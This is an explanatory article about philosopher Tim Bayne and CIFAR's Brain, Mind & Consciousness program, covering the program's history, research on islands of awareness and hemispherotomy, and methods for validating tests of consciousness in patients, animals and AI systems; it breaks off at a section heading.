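# Tim Bayne and CIFAR's Brain, Mind and Consciousness Program

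## The program and Bayne's place in it

Tim Bayne, a philosopher of mind at Monash University in Melbourne, is one of three co-directors of Brain, Mind & Consciousness, a research program that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) founded in 2014. The other two are the neuroscientists Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, and Liad Mudrik, of Tel Aviv University. CIFAR is a non-profit organisation that takes on questions too large for one discipline and pays for an international group of researchers to meet over several years to work on each. The members of this program, mostly neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, study what consciousness is and how it arises. CIFAR's web page *Brain, Mind & Consciousness* lists twelve fellows and four advisors besides the directors.

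### The problem of report

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. Nobody can inspect another creature's experience directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. For instance, they show a volunteer a faint image and ask whether the volunteer saw it. This works well enough for experiments with healthy, awake adults, but in other cases it can lead researchers to miss consciousness that is present or to attribute consciousness where there is none.

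People can sometimes act on what is in front of them without the experience that would normally accompany the action. Falk (2016), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, describes DF, a patient whom the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale studied at Western University in Ontario. Carbon monoxide had damaged DF's brain, and she could no longer make out shapes. When Goodale held up a pencil, she could not tell whether it was upright or on its side, yet when she reached for it, her hand turned to the correct angle every time. Goodale came to think that the brain handles visual information along two pathways, one that supports visual experience and another that guides the limbs, and that DF had lost the use of the first. Someone who watched only her hand would have wrongly concluded that she experienced the pencil's orientation.

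The opposite case matters more for patient care. Patients in a vegetative state wake and sleep but do not respond to commands, and doctors long assumed they were unaware. Adrian Owen, a neuroscientist also at Western, put one such patient in a brain scanner five months after a traffic accident and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then to imagine walking through her house. In healthy people, the first task activates an area involved in movement and the second an area involved in finding one's way around. Owen saw the same two responses in her. He later used the method to hold slow conversations, in which imagining tennis meant yes and imagining the house meant no. Irving (2024) reports in *How does the brain give rise to the mind?* that researchers have since scanned more than 1,300 patients in similar conditions, and that about one in five showed some level of consciousness.

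Owen's method gives these patients another way to report, but they still have to hear an instruction, understand it and keep to it. The method therefore doesn't help with a newborn or a fish, and it would miss a conscious patient who could no longer follow speech. Machines pose the opposite problem. People used to treat the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, as a test for consciousness. Owen pointed out to Irving that many AI systems now pass it easily while most toddlers would fail. He concluded only that the field needs a new test, and did not draw a conclusion about whether machines or toddlers are conscious.

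The program's members have disagreed about how hard consciousness is to explain. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why brain activity should feel like anything at all. Bayne told Falk that he sometimes sympathises with the view that this question will remain however much neuroscience explains. Owen and Stanislas Dehaene, who was then a fellow and is now an advisor, expected the mystery to disappear once scientists understood the brain processes involved. Researchers can work on detecting consciousness without settling this disagreement, since a sign of consciousness may be reliable before anyone can explain why.

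### From the human brain to other systems

The program began as a competition entry. In April 2013 CIFAR invited researchers around the world to propose new networks. Western News, the university's newspaper, reported at the time that CIFAR received 280 letters of interest and picked seven finalists (a later story gave the number of letters as 260). One finalist was Owen and Goodale's proposal for a network of neuroscientists, philosophers, ethicists and clinicians. In 2014 CIFAR chose it as one of four winners and began to appoint directors, advisors and fellows. Owen and Goodale became the first co-directors.

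Two years later the Azrieli Foundation, a Canadian philanthropy, gave CIFAR $10 million, according to Newswire.ca's *Azrieli Foundation makes landmark 10 million gift for advanced research*. CIFAR (2016) described the gift as the largest it had ever received from a philanthropic foundation. The money funded both this program and a separate scheme for early-career scholars. The program carried the foundation's name for some years, but CIFAR has since dropped the name and now credits an anonymous partner.

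CIFAR announced the program's first renewal on 26 March 2020. On the same day it published *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness* (Rutka, 2020), which reported that Seth, a fellow since 2016, was taking over from Goodale. Goodale remained as a fellow, and Owen stayed on as co-director. The University of Sussex had already announced Seth's appointment on 20 January in *Neuroscientist named co-director with leading consciousness research program* (Vowles, 2020). The second renewal came on 4 March 2026.

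The program's aims changed considerably over these twelve years. Owen and Goodale's founding question was about the biological basis of human consciousness, specifically the consciousness "that sets us apart from other species". When CIFAR (2015) presented the new program to donors, the question had become "What makes the human brain conscious?" Both questions are about humans, and the first nearly assumes that only humans have the interesting kind of consciousness. Farrow (2020) reported in *CIFAR completes review of four research programs* that, for the second term, the members planned to move away from broad exploration and add education, art, policy, virtual reality and artificial intelligence to their core work on the human brain.

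The 2026 aims are wider in a different way. In *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026*, Do (2026) describes a program that studies consciousness "across humans, nonhuman animals and synthetic biological systems". Its members intend to find out what conscious experience evolved to do, develop clinical and computational markers for detecting it, and chart how much human experience varies. Which systems are conscious is now a research question, and detecting consciousness is a stated goal, though the founding question did not mention it. Do lists artificial intelligence with neuroscience and philosophy among the disciplines the program draws on, but not among the systems to be studied. CIFAR's program page still uses the older framing of consciousness as what separates humans from other species.

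### How CIFAR works

CIFAR's programs run for five-year terms. According to CIFAR's *Research Programs*, each normally has one or two directors and 20 to 40 fellows and advisors, so having three co-directors is unusual. Members meet twice a year in different parts of the world, often alongside a conference that many would attend anyway. According to Mann (2019), in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, CIFAR covers travel and pays each fellow a stipend, and the fellows use the meetings to get one another's criticism of unpublished or unfinished work. The meetings are by invitation only.

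Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED, 2022) evaluated CIFAR's federal funding and found that CIFAR mainly pays to bring researchers together, while the three national granting councils pay for salaries, equipment and the research itself. The councils' combined budget was about 100 times CIFAR's. CIFAR does give members small grants for risky, early-stage joint projects, worth up to $50,000 each at the time of the evaluation. Fellows from two programs used one of these grants for a project on the roots of consciousness in infants, and then won $2.5 million from one of the councils.

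When ISED surveyed members of CIFAR's research programs, 24% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR, and another 63% said it might have happened anyway but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. These answers are weak evidence about this program, because they come from people who benefit from the money, the response rate was 30%, and the survey covered all of CIFAR's research programs. Particular cases are more informative. According to Brain Canada's *Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, which describes the program in its early years, discussions at a meeting prompted Sheena Josselyn, a neuroscientist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, to test how memories interact. Her group found that two memories in mice become linked when they recruit overlapping sets of neurons. A meeting in December 2018 also prompted the work on islands of awareness, in which Bayne took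 part.

CIFAR offers more generous terms to younger researchers. Its Global Scholars, who must be in their first years as independent investigators, receive 100,000 Canadian dollars over two years that is not tied to a specific project (CIFAR, 2026). They join a program's meetings as equal participants and can apply for the small grants. Brain, Mind & Consciousness is among the five programs recruiting scholars for 2027 to 2029.

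At the end of each term, CIFAR reviews a program to decide whether to renew it. Farrow describes the procedure. A panel of four or five outside experts meets for two days, sits in on part of a program meeting, and questions the members and both the current and the proposed leaders. The panel judges the quality of the research, the team, the leadership and the likely impact, and considers both the record of the last five years and the plan for the next five. CIFAR's Research Council discusses the panel's report and helps the president make a recommendation, and the board decides. In 2020 the board renewed three of the four programs under review and closed the fourth, on the molecular architecture of life. In 2026 it renewed six and decided to end one, on decarbonisation.

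### Bayne as fellow and co-director

Bayne belonged to the program from its first term. Falk called him a senior fellow in June 2016, when he was dividing his time between Monash and Western, the home university of both founding directors.

Bayne most likely became co-director in the second half of 2024. On 12 December 2024, Khan (2024), in *Shaping the Future*, named him and Mudrik among the co-directors CIFAR had appointed that year and described them as former fellows of the program, but gave no day or month for the appointments. On 13 June 2024, Irving had still described Owen as one of two co-directors. The June date is the less reliable of the two limits because CIFAR's descriptions of Owen can be out of date. Its current program page lists him as a fellow but, in an older passage further up, still calls him co-director.

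Bayne was almost certainly still a fellow when he and twelve colleagues published their paper on tests for consciousness in May 2024, because the June article still listed Owen as co-director. In its impact report for 2024–2025, CIFAR describes what appears to be the same study and calls Bayne, Mudrik and Seth "Co-Directors". Seth already held that title when the paper was published, but Bayne and Mudrik seem to have received it later.

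Little is public about what a co-director does. One documented task is managing admissions to the program's winter schools, which Owen and Seth did with the program's Global Scholars before Bayne's appointment, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School in CIFAR's Brain Mind & Consciousness Program*. Co-directors also answer to the review panels. If the latest panel followed the procedure that Farrow described, it questioned Bayne, Mudrik and Seth about their plans for the third term. That would make the three answerable for the 2026 aims, but it would not show who wrote them. CIFAR's profile, *Tim Bayne*, gives his title but not his date of appointment or his duties, and the program page does not explain how the three divide the work. Since the meetings are closed, an outsider cannot tell what Bayne has put on their agendas or whom he has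 helped to recruit.

His research interests are much better documented, and several of them predate the program. His 2010 book *The Unity of Consciousness* is about the way a person's experiences at a given moment, such as hearing a voice and seeing a face, seem to belong to a single whole. Bayne thinks that such structural features can constrain theories of consciousness. If experience is unified, for example, a theory that ties it to many separate brain processes must explain how the unity comes about. He has also written about whether thinking has its own experiential character, as seeing and hearing do.

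Of Bayne's interests, measuring consciousness is the closest to the program's present aims. According to Monash University, he is currently researching whether it is possible to build a "consciousness meter", an instrument that would detect consciousness in a system without relying on what the system says about itself. From September 2016 to March 2021 he led a project on a framework for such a device. The Australian Research Council funded it, in line with the usual arrangement in which CIFAR pays for meetings and a national council pays for research. *Tim Bayne*, a profile from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy at Western, lists the cases he had in mind as people with brain damage, infants and nonhuman animals. The profile of the same name on The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, adds artificial systems.

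A consciousness metre with a single scale makes sense only if conscious states can be ranked from less to more. Bayne, Owen and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy examined whether they can be in a 2016 paper, "Are there levels of consciousness?" Dreaming, drowsiness and light sedation may differ from ordinary wakefulness in several respects at once, in which case no single number would capture the difference. A metre would also be hard to validate. Engineers can check a new thermometer against an old one, but a consciousness metre can be checked only against the reports of people who are able to give them, and those people need it least. According to CIFAR's profile, Bayne's current research focuses on whether such a metre is possible and how to validate new methods of detecting consciousness.

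## Islands of awareness: from a program meeting to an experiment

The work on islands of awareness began with an exchange among three of the program's fellows. At the December 2018 meeting, Marcello Massimini, a neurophysiologist at the University of Milan, gave a short talk about a patient who has emerged from a coma and is conscious but cannot interact with anyone. Seth, who was not yet co-director, said he had been thinking about hemispherotomy. In this operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect all or much of a damaged hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply, so its neurons may stay active. Bayne had just flown in from Australia and could not sleep. In an account quoted in *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (Farrow, 2020), he says he stayed up until 5 a.m. writing about the philosophical questions his colleagues had raised and sent them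 an outline by breakfast.

In January 2020 Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* whether a brain, or part of one, could be conscious with no connection to its body or surroundings. They define an island of awareness as a conscious stream that is not shaped by sensory input from the world or the body and cannot be expressed through motor output. Owen's patient who imagined playing tennis was covertly conscious, meaning that her behaviour gave no sign of it, but she was not an island because she could still hear.

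Some people come close to being islands for a time. The anaesthetic ketamine can cut patients off from the world and their own bodies while they have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the peripheral nerves, paralysis is so complete that it can mimic brain death, yet some patients later recall having been vividly conscious while paralysed. Researchers know about these experiences only because the patients recovered and described them, but nobody could ever describe the experiences of a true island.

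### Three places to look

Bayne and colleagues discuss three kinds of system that might contain islands. One is a whole brain kept alive outside the body. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues reported an experiment on pigs' brains removed up to four hours after death. They pumped a solution carrying oxygen and nutrients through the brains, which restored circulation and many cell functions for several hours. They saw spontaneous activity at synapses but no coordinated activity across the brain. The solution also contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show what such a brain might do without it.

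The isolated hemisphere is another candidate. Surgeons cut the pathways that join it to the other hemisphere, to the brainstem and to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The patient remains conscious because the other hemisphere is still connected, but it is not known whether the isolated one has experiences of its own. The isolation may also be incomplete, since a few fibres can survive and, in some patients, signals from the nose still reach the isolated cortex.

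The remaining candidate is the cerebral organoid, a small three-dimensional structure that researchers grow from stem cells and that resembles parts of a developing human brain. Some organoids produce electrical waves rather like those of premature babies. An organoid has never interacted with the world, which counts against its being conscious if consciousness requires a history of such interaction. But it has grown as an intact whole, without the damage that surgery or death does to a brain.

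Each case raises different ethical questions. If someone revived a human brain and found complex activity in it, would the person who had died still exist? If an isolated hemisphere is conscious, it might belong to a second subject whose interests differ from those of the patient who can speak, or the patient might be one subject with two streams of experience. Organoids raise questions about moral status, such as whether animal welfare law should cover them and whether researchers may deliberately make conscious ones. Seth told Farrow that current organoids are unlikely to be conscious, but he wanted the ethics settled early because even a tiny chance of producing large numbers of things that can suffer should be taken seriously.

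### How far Massimini's argument reaches

Massimini thinks logic is enough to show that islands exist in brain-injured patients. People can be blind, deaf, paralysed or without bodily sensation and still be conscious. He asks us to imagine a patient with an extreme combination of these losses who can still communicate by faintly blinking one eye. If the last nerve fibre to the eyelid were then cut, he sees no reason why the patient's inner life should disappear, because the cut is outside the brain and damages nothing within it.

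A patient who answers questions must still hear or feel them, so cutting the eyelid's nerve removes only the output. Creating an island would also require cutting the last sensory route. Evidence from real patients makes it plausible that consciousness would survive this. People who go blind can keep visual imagery and dreams, and Bayne and colleagues cite a report of a conscious patient who had lost sight, hearing, touch and movement together. Anyone who still holds that consciousness ends when the last connection is cut would have to explain why that connection matters so much more than all the others.

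This supports islands of awareness in a whole brain but not in an isolated hemisphere, because hemispherotomy cuts inside the brain. The cortex of Massimini's imagined patient is still connected to the brainstem and thalamus, while the isolated hemisphere is disconnected from both. Whether that rules out consciousness depends on what the brainstem and thalamus contribute.

Neuroscientists often call these deeper structures "enabling factors", and the 2020 paper distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. A causal enabling factor brings about a state that something else could also have caused, as lightning starts a forest fire that a cigarette could have started. If the deeper structures are enabling in this sense, cortex alone could be conscious if something else, such as electrical or chemical stimulation, kept it active enough. A constitutive enabling factor is part of the physical basis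 of consciousness itself. In that case an isolated hemisphere could never be conscious, however it was stimulated, though a whole brain outside the body still might be. It's also possible that the brainstem's activating systems, for example, are causal, while some parts of the thalamus that bind distant areas of cortex together are constitutive.

Even the causal reading offers limited support for islands in actual patients. On that reading, an isolated hemisphere could be conscious if something replaced the missing input, but surgeons do not replace it.

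The three authors gave Farrow different views of what the discovery of an island would mean. Massimini thought it would challenge functionalism, which he described as the view that conscious brains are devices that compute on sensory inputs and produce interesting behaviour. His target is a functionalism of inputs and outputs. A functionalist who cares about how states inside the brain affect one another could accept an island, since those relations might survive the disconnection. Seth thought it would put pressure on externalism, the view that the body or environment is part of the physical basis of consciousness and not just an influence on it. An island would be a direct counterexample. Bayne was the most reserved. He thought that the two major theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, could both be developed to allow for islands, so finding one would give theorists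 a useful data point without refuting either theory.

### Measuring complexity from inside

A test for islands has to work without instructions or replies. The main candidate in the 2020 paper is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Massimini's group had helped to develop. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the head and delivers a brief pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex below it fire. Electrodes on the scalp then record how the activity spreads, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). A computer calculates how complex the response was from how far the recording can be compressed.

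Repetition makes the brain's response easier to compress, as it does with a string of digits. The string 01010101 shortens to "01, four times", but 01101000 has no such obvious shortcut. If the pulse sets off one uniform wave, or activity that dies out near the coil, a short description covers the whole response and the index is low. The index is high when many regions respond in different ways, because the record then contains little repetition. Researchers have found that PCI can detect consciousness in people who are dreaming or under ketamine, and in some patients who are unresponsive after a brain injury.

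The pulse reaches the cortex directly and the electrodes pick up the cortex's response, so the person does not need to see, hear, understand or move. PCI, unlike Owen's method, could therefore in principle work on an island.

PCI is harder to use on an isolated hemisphere. Stimulating the hemisphere carries risks because it comes from a brain prone to epilepsy, and it is unclear where to draw the line between conscious and unconscious. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a critical letter published later in 2020, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen pointed out that researchers had set PCI's threshold using people's behaviour or reports, which an island lacks by definition. They also objected to placing consciousness on a single scale, a difficulty that Bayne, Owen and Hohwy had examined in 2016.

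Bayne and colleagues had already conceded part of this. A threshold that works for adult brains may fail for unusual tissue. An organoid might produce brain-like activity without any experience, or have experiences that depend on a quite different kind of activity. They proposed extending tested measures step by step to harder cases, a strategy Bayne later developed in his work on validating tests for consciousness. They also accepted that PCI could at most show that an island has experiences, not what those experiences are like.

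### What brain scans had suggested

Of the three candidates, only the isolated hemisphere is found in living patients whom doctors already monitor and scan. The first evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues examined two children about three years after surgery. Blood flow in the isolated hemispheres was low, but they still had the usual large-scale networks, which are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together.

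The team then applied a computer classifier to the older patient only. It had been trained on brain-injured adults, 26 of them minimally conscious and 19 in a vegetative state. It gave his isolated hemisphere a 0.65 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious group, and his healthy hemisphere 0.96. The classifier could assign only these two categories, so the 0.65 does not mean a 65% chance of consciousness. It placed even the healthy hemisphere in the minimally conscious group, although the patient was attending an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. Blauwblomme and colleagues treat the result as indicative only.

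Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues in Bonn have since analysed scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy, in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026). In eight of them, the isolated hemisphere was intact enough to examine for the default-mode network, which is active when people daydream, remember or plan. Activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together much as in healthy controls. But the normal opposition between this network and other areas, where one becomes more active as the other becomes less so, had weakened. The Bonn group regards the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and takes the weakened opposition to mean that any consciousness present might be at a reduced level.

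Evidence of this kind cannot show that an island exists, because large-scale networks, including the default-mode network, can also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma.

### The EEG study of ten children

Measuring the electrical activity itself gave a different result. In October 2025, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues published *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, the first comparison of EEG in awake patients before and after the operation. Massimini was the senior author, and Bayne and Seth, by then both co-directors of the program, were among the 14 authors. In the press release, *Disconnected cerebral hemisphere in epilepsy patients shows sleep-like state during wakefulness*, Seth traced the study to the earlier philosophical discussions about islands.

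The team used routine clinical recordings of ten children treated at Niguarda Hospital in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording, which took place up to a year before surgery. The second took place 7 to 35 months after surgery, with an average of 20 months. During the recordings the children lay awake on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist removed every stretch with epileptic discharges, which left an average of about seven minutes per recording.

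After surgery, large slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second appeared over the isolated cortex, and their power rose in all ten children. The opposite hemisphere showed no significant slowing, although it had also lost its connections to the isolated one. The researchers therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex.

They also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of the EEG falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. Suppose a recording has a power of 100 units at 1 cycle per second and 10 units at 10 cycles per second. Power falls tenfold as frequency rises tenfold, so the exponent is −1. If power fell from 400 units to 4 over the same range, a hundredfold drop, the exponent would be −2. A more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates more. In practice, the researchers fit a line through many frequencies,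 with both axes on logarithmic scales. The exponent suits damaged brains because it depends on the relative power at different frequencies. If there were half as much active tissue and power halved at every frequency, the exponent would stay the same.

The exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. To interpret the values, Colombo and colleagues compared them with values from recordings of 44 children without neurological abnormalities who had fallen asleep during a daytime EEG. Non-REM sleep ranges from stage N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest.

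| Cortex | Where its spectral exponent fell |
|---|---|
| Opposite hemisphere, before and after surgery | Closest to wakefulness |
| Damaged cortex before surgery | Between wakefulness and N1, close to N1 |
| Isolated cortex after surgery | Between N2 and N3 |

After surgery, nine of the ten isolated cortices had values outside the waking range. The tenth had a lower value than all but one of the waking children.

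The 2020 paper had raised the possibility that an isolated hemisphere would fall into deep sleep. It cited experiments in which a large enough slab of cortex, cut off from the rest of the brain, settled into a slow rhythm of about one cycle per second. The new study found similar slow waves in humans, lasting for years. This isn't quite sleep, as Seth told Scientific American in January 2026 (*Can a severed brain remain conscious?*). The isolated cortex produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates in normal sleep, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's.

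### Why the conclusion is provisional

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Their best argument comes from studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep and asked what they had been experiencing. Strong slow activity combined with weak fast activity predicts that the sleeper will report no experience, and the isolated cortex shows the same combination. Slow waves could plausibly reduce or abolish awareness because neurons repeatedly fall silent together during them, which interrupts the complex interactions that many researchers think consciousness needs.

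But deep sleep is an imperfect benchmark. In one large survey, people woken from N3 reported no experience only about 70% of the time. Slow waves can also occur in people who are awake. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* (Frohlich, Bird and colleagues, 2020) describes children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, who act voluntarily while their EEG shows large slow waves typical of unconsciousness. A later review, *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations*, covers drugs that increase slow activity without causing unconsciousness.

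These exceptions weaken the inference more than their rarity might suggest. Nobody concludes from the EEG that a child with Angelman syndrome is unconscious, because the child's behaviour shows otherwise. An isolated hemisphere produces no behaviour that could correct a mistaken reading, and it is also very unusual brain tissue. Massimini told Scientific American that slow waves are "not watertight" as a stand-in for unconsciousness. The study's title became more cautious before publication. The preprint, *Hemispherotomy*, had the subtitle "cortical islands of deep sleep in awake humans", whereas the published title refers only to "sleep-like slow waves". Colombo said in the press release that the team had faced different perspectives during revision.

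The data also have limits. The study had only ten patients, activity in the damaged cortex was already slightly slowed before surgery, and the team had no recordings of the children asleep. Scalp electrodes can miss a small region that behaves differently from its surroundings. Recordings from inside the skull would help, and so would PCI, which can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. Bauer and colleagues, who are more open to the possibility of an island, also recommend PCI as the next test. A low score would strengthen the case against awareness but wouldn't resolve Cecconi and colleagues' objection about thresholds.

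None of this settles the other two cases. The slow waves seem to come from losing the brainstem and thalamus, and a whole brain kept alive outside the body would still have both. For the same reason, the study doesn't undermine Massimini's argument about the locked-in patient. Organoids, unlike an isolated hemisphere, did not develop inside a person with a body and an environment. Bayne has become openly sceptical about them, and in 2024 he and Croxford published "The case against organoid consciousness". He remains undecided about whole brains. He told Scientific American that he was tempted by the idea that a brain could in principle be a complete island. He added that many researchers think consciousness evolved to help moving organisms deal with their environment, which would tie it closely to sensory input and the control of behaviour.

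## Tests for consciousness and how to validate them

The problem with PCI's threshold arises for any test for consciousness, or C-test, used on a being that cannot report its experiences. Bayne, Seth and colleagues discussed this problem in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, published in May 2024, when Bayne was probably still a fellow. All thirteen authors, including Mudrik, Massimini and Owen, listed the program as an affiliation. They say that most existing C-tests are of limited use, and that there is no C-test for many of the populations that most need one.

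### Command following and the AI consciousness test

Owen's tennis-and-house method is a command-following test. A patient who passes has presumably heard the instruction, understood it and chosen to comply, so clinicians take a pass as good evidence of consciousness. Failing is much weaker evidence that a patient is unconscious, because the patient may be conscious but deaf.

The philosopher Susan Schneider designed the AI consciousness test. The system must be "boxed", meaning that its developers keep it away from what people say about consciousness. It passes if it still begins to use concepts of inner experience appropriately. A system that had never come across the idea of experience would have little reason to talk about it unless it had experiences. Today's language models can't take the test fairly because they learn from human writing, which is full of talk about experience.

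Even if a system is properly boxed, the test might not convince the people it is meant to persuade. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) call this the "audience problem" in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Someone who suspects that a computer has the wrong architecture for consciousness can suspect, for the same reason, that it could come up with talk of experience without having any experiences.

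### How C-tests differ

Bayne and colleagues classify C-tests along four dimensions. The first is the target population, the kind of system a test is for. Command-following tests work only on subjects that understand language, and PCI works only on systems with something like a cortex. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Many Minds, quoted by Templeton World Charity Foundation, Bayne said the "holy grail" would be a test something like a thermometer that one could point at anything. He and his colleagues are more guarded in their 2024 paper, where they acknowledge that a universal test may be unattainable.

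Specificity is the share of non-conscious systems that fail the test, so a highly specific test produces few false positives. Sensitivity is the share of conscious systems that pass, so a highly sensitive test produces few false negatives. In brain-injured patients, command following is probably very specific but not very sensitive. In AI systems, it is probably very sensitive but not very specific, because a chatbot can follow instructions whether or not it is conscious. Both figures therefore depend on the population being tested, so a figure from one population may not hold in another.

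Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends partly on ethics. Many philosophers think that a being capable of pleasure or suffering has interests that others must take into account. Someone who worries most about overlooking such a being, as an animal welfare campaigner might, could reasonably accept more false positives to miss fewer conscious animals.

The remaining dimension, rational confidence, is how well the evidence supports the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Two tests might both have an estimated specificity of 95%, with one estimate based on many studies and the other on little more than a guess. People's judgment that a healthy adult in front of them is conscious has the highest level of rational confidence. Bayne and colleagues don't expect any test to reach that level soon, least of all for systems very unlike humans.

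### Borrowing support from accepted tests and theories

Researchers cannot directly measure a test's sensitivity and specificity without already knowing which members of a population are conscious. With brain-injured patients, they can at least check whether those who passed the test later recovered. For infants, animals and AI systems, it is much less clear what later outcome would count as evidence that the test works.

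One way round the problem is redeployment, in which researchers argue that a new test is a variant of one that people already accept. Doctors already accept squeezing a hand on request as a sign that a patient is conscious. If following a command with a movement counts, there seems to be no reason why following one with mental imagery should not. The argument is simple and needs no theory of consciousness. But it works only within the population where the original test is accepted, so it cannot justify using command following to test chatbots. It also depends on command following being good evidence of consciousness, although Bayne and colleagues doubt that this needs much defence for patients.

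Another strategy relies on a theory of consciousness. Integrated information theory inspired PCI, for example. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many parts of the brain share. It supports a test in which researchers play a repeated pattern of sounds, break it, and look for a brain response showing that the listener has detected the change in the overall pattern. Unlike redeployment, a theory can explain why a test should work and may indicate what to look for in an unfamiliar system.

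It is difficult to base a test on a theory of consciousness because researchers disagree about which of more than twenty theories is right. They could combine many tests and weight each by its theory's support among experts, but Bayne and colleagues doubt that this would produce agreement about any particular test. In addition, most theories describe healthy human adults, and it is often unclear what they imply for anything else. Global workspace theory, for example, does not yet specify what would count as a workspace in an octopus or a computer.

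Using a theory of consciousness to choose C-tests also risks circularity. Researchers need C-tests to find out whether a theory is right about which systems are conscious, so if they chose the tests on the basis of that theory, they would be assuming what they set out to test. They could judge theories only on people who can report, but they would still have to justify applying the most successful theory to everyone else.

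### The iterative natural kind strategy

Bayne and colleagues prefer a strategy that accepts some circularity and tries to make use of it. They treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature and not just a surface resemblance. Their model is the study of heat. Before thermometers, people judged temperature by touch. They came to trust early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with those judgements, and once scientists understood heat better, they could use thermometers to correct touch. Thermometer readings still agree with touch that boiling water is hotter than ice, but when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand, we trust the thermometer.

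For consciousness, everyday signs such as verbal report and following commands take the place of touch. Researchers start with the consensus population, the healthy, awake adults who everyone agrees are conscious and who can describe their experience. They try several tests on these people and give more credence to those that agree with verbal report and with one another. The tests should work in different ways, because agreement between two tests is weak evidence if both are prone to the same mistake.

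Next, the researchers move to a neighbouring population, such as sleepers or people with brain injuries. They use their existing credence in each test as a starting estimate, and they may add a test that made no sense for healthy adults. They then check again which tests agree. In the paper's illustration, four tests agree in the consensus population, but in one neighbouring population the third no longer agrees with the first, and a newly added fifth agrees with none of the others. The researchers then lower their credence in the tests that disagree with others, for both the neighbouring population and the consensus population. They use the revised credences as the starting point for the next population, which is further from the consensus population.

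The order matters because everyday judgements about consciousness are most reliable for the populations most like us. Researchers can rely less on intuition as they study less similar populations, but by then their tests have a record in the populations already studied. If the tests turn out to track a common feature, researchers have a principled reason to extend them further.

Researchers can measure how often a test misses consciousness by using it on people who are all conscious. To measure how often it gives false positives, they need cases where consciousness is thought to be absent, such as dreamless sleep. But the evidence there is a sleeper's later report of having experienced nothing, and the sleeper may have forgotten. The comparison with heat is also imperfect, because scientists can put two kinds of thermometer into the same water, whereas many C-tests cannot be used on the same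 systems. For example, no one can check PCI against the AI consciousness test in a language model, because a language model has no cortex to stimulate.

### When two tests disagree

Suppose an unresponsive patient passes one C-test by imagining tennis on command but fails another by showing no sign of following the plot of a film clip. Bayne and colleagues would first ask whether the failed test was suitable for this patient and properly carried out. If it was, either the pass is a false positive or the fail is a false negative. To judge which, they suggest Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability that the patient is conscious and adjusts it according to how likely each result would be if the patient were conscious and if they were not.

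The following figures are invented. The patient has a 30% prior chance of being conscious. The command-following test has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 98%, and the film test has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%. Among conscious patients, and among unconscious ones, the tests are independent, so one result doesn't help predict the other. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 such patients.

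| Group | Conscious | Not conscious | Share conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Pass command following | 750 | 140 | 84% |
| Pass command following, fail the film test | 525 | 133 | 80% |

Passing the first test raises the chance that the patient is conscious from 30% to 84%, because unconscious patients almost never pass it. Failing the second test then lowers the chance only to about 80%, because most conscious patients fail it.

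The answer depends on the assumptions. With a prior of 10%, the same two results would leave the chance of consciousness at about 51%. It is also doubtful that the tests are independent, because a patient who has passed the first can evidently hear and understand speech, and so should be more likely to follow a film. If 60% of conscious patients who passed the first test also passed the second, failing the second would lower the chance to about 69%. Bayne and colleagues admit that good priors are hard to find, but they think the method is still worth using because it forces researchers to state their assumptions.

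Suppose an AI system has the same 30% prior and takes a command-following test with 99% sensitivity but only 5% specificity (again, invented figures). Of 10,000 such systems, 2,970 conscious ones and 6,650 non-conscious ones would pass, so a pass would raise the chance of consciousness only from 30% to about 31%. A fail would change it far more, lowering it to about 8%. Although the procedure looks much the same, a pass that would be strong evidence of consciousness in the patient is almost no evidence of it in the machine.

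### Where animals belong

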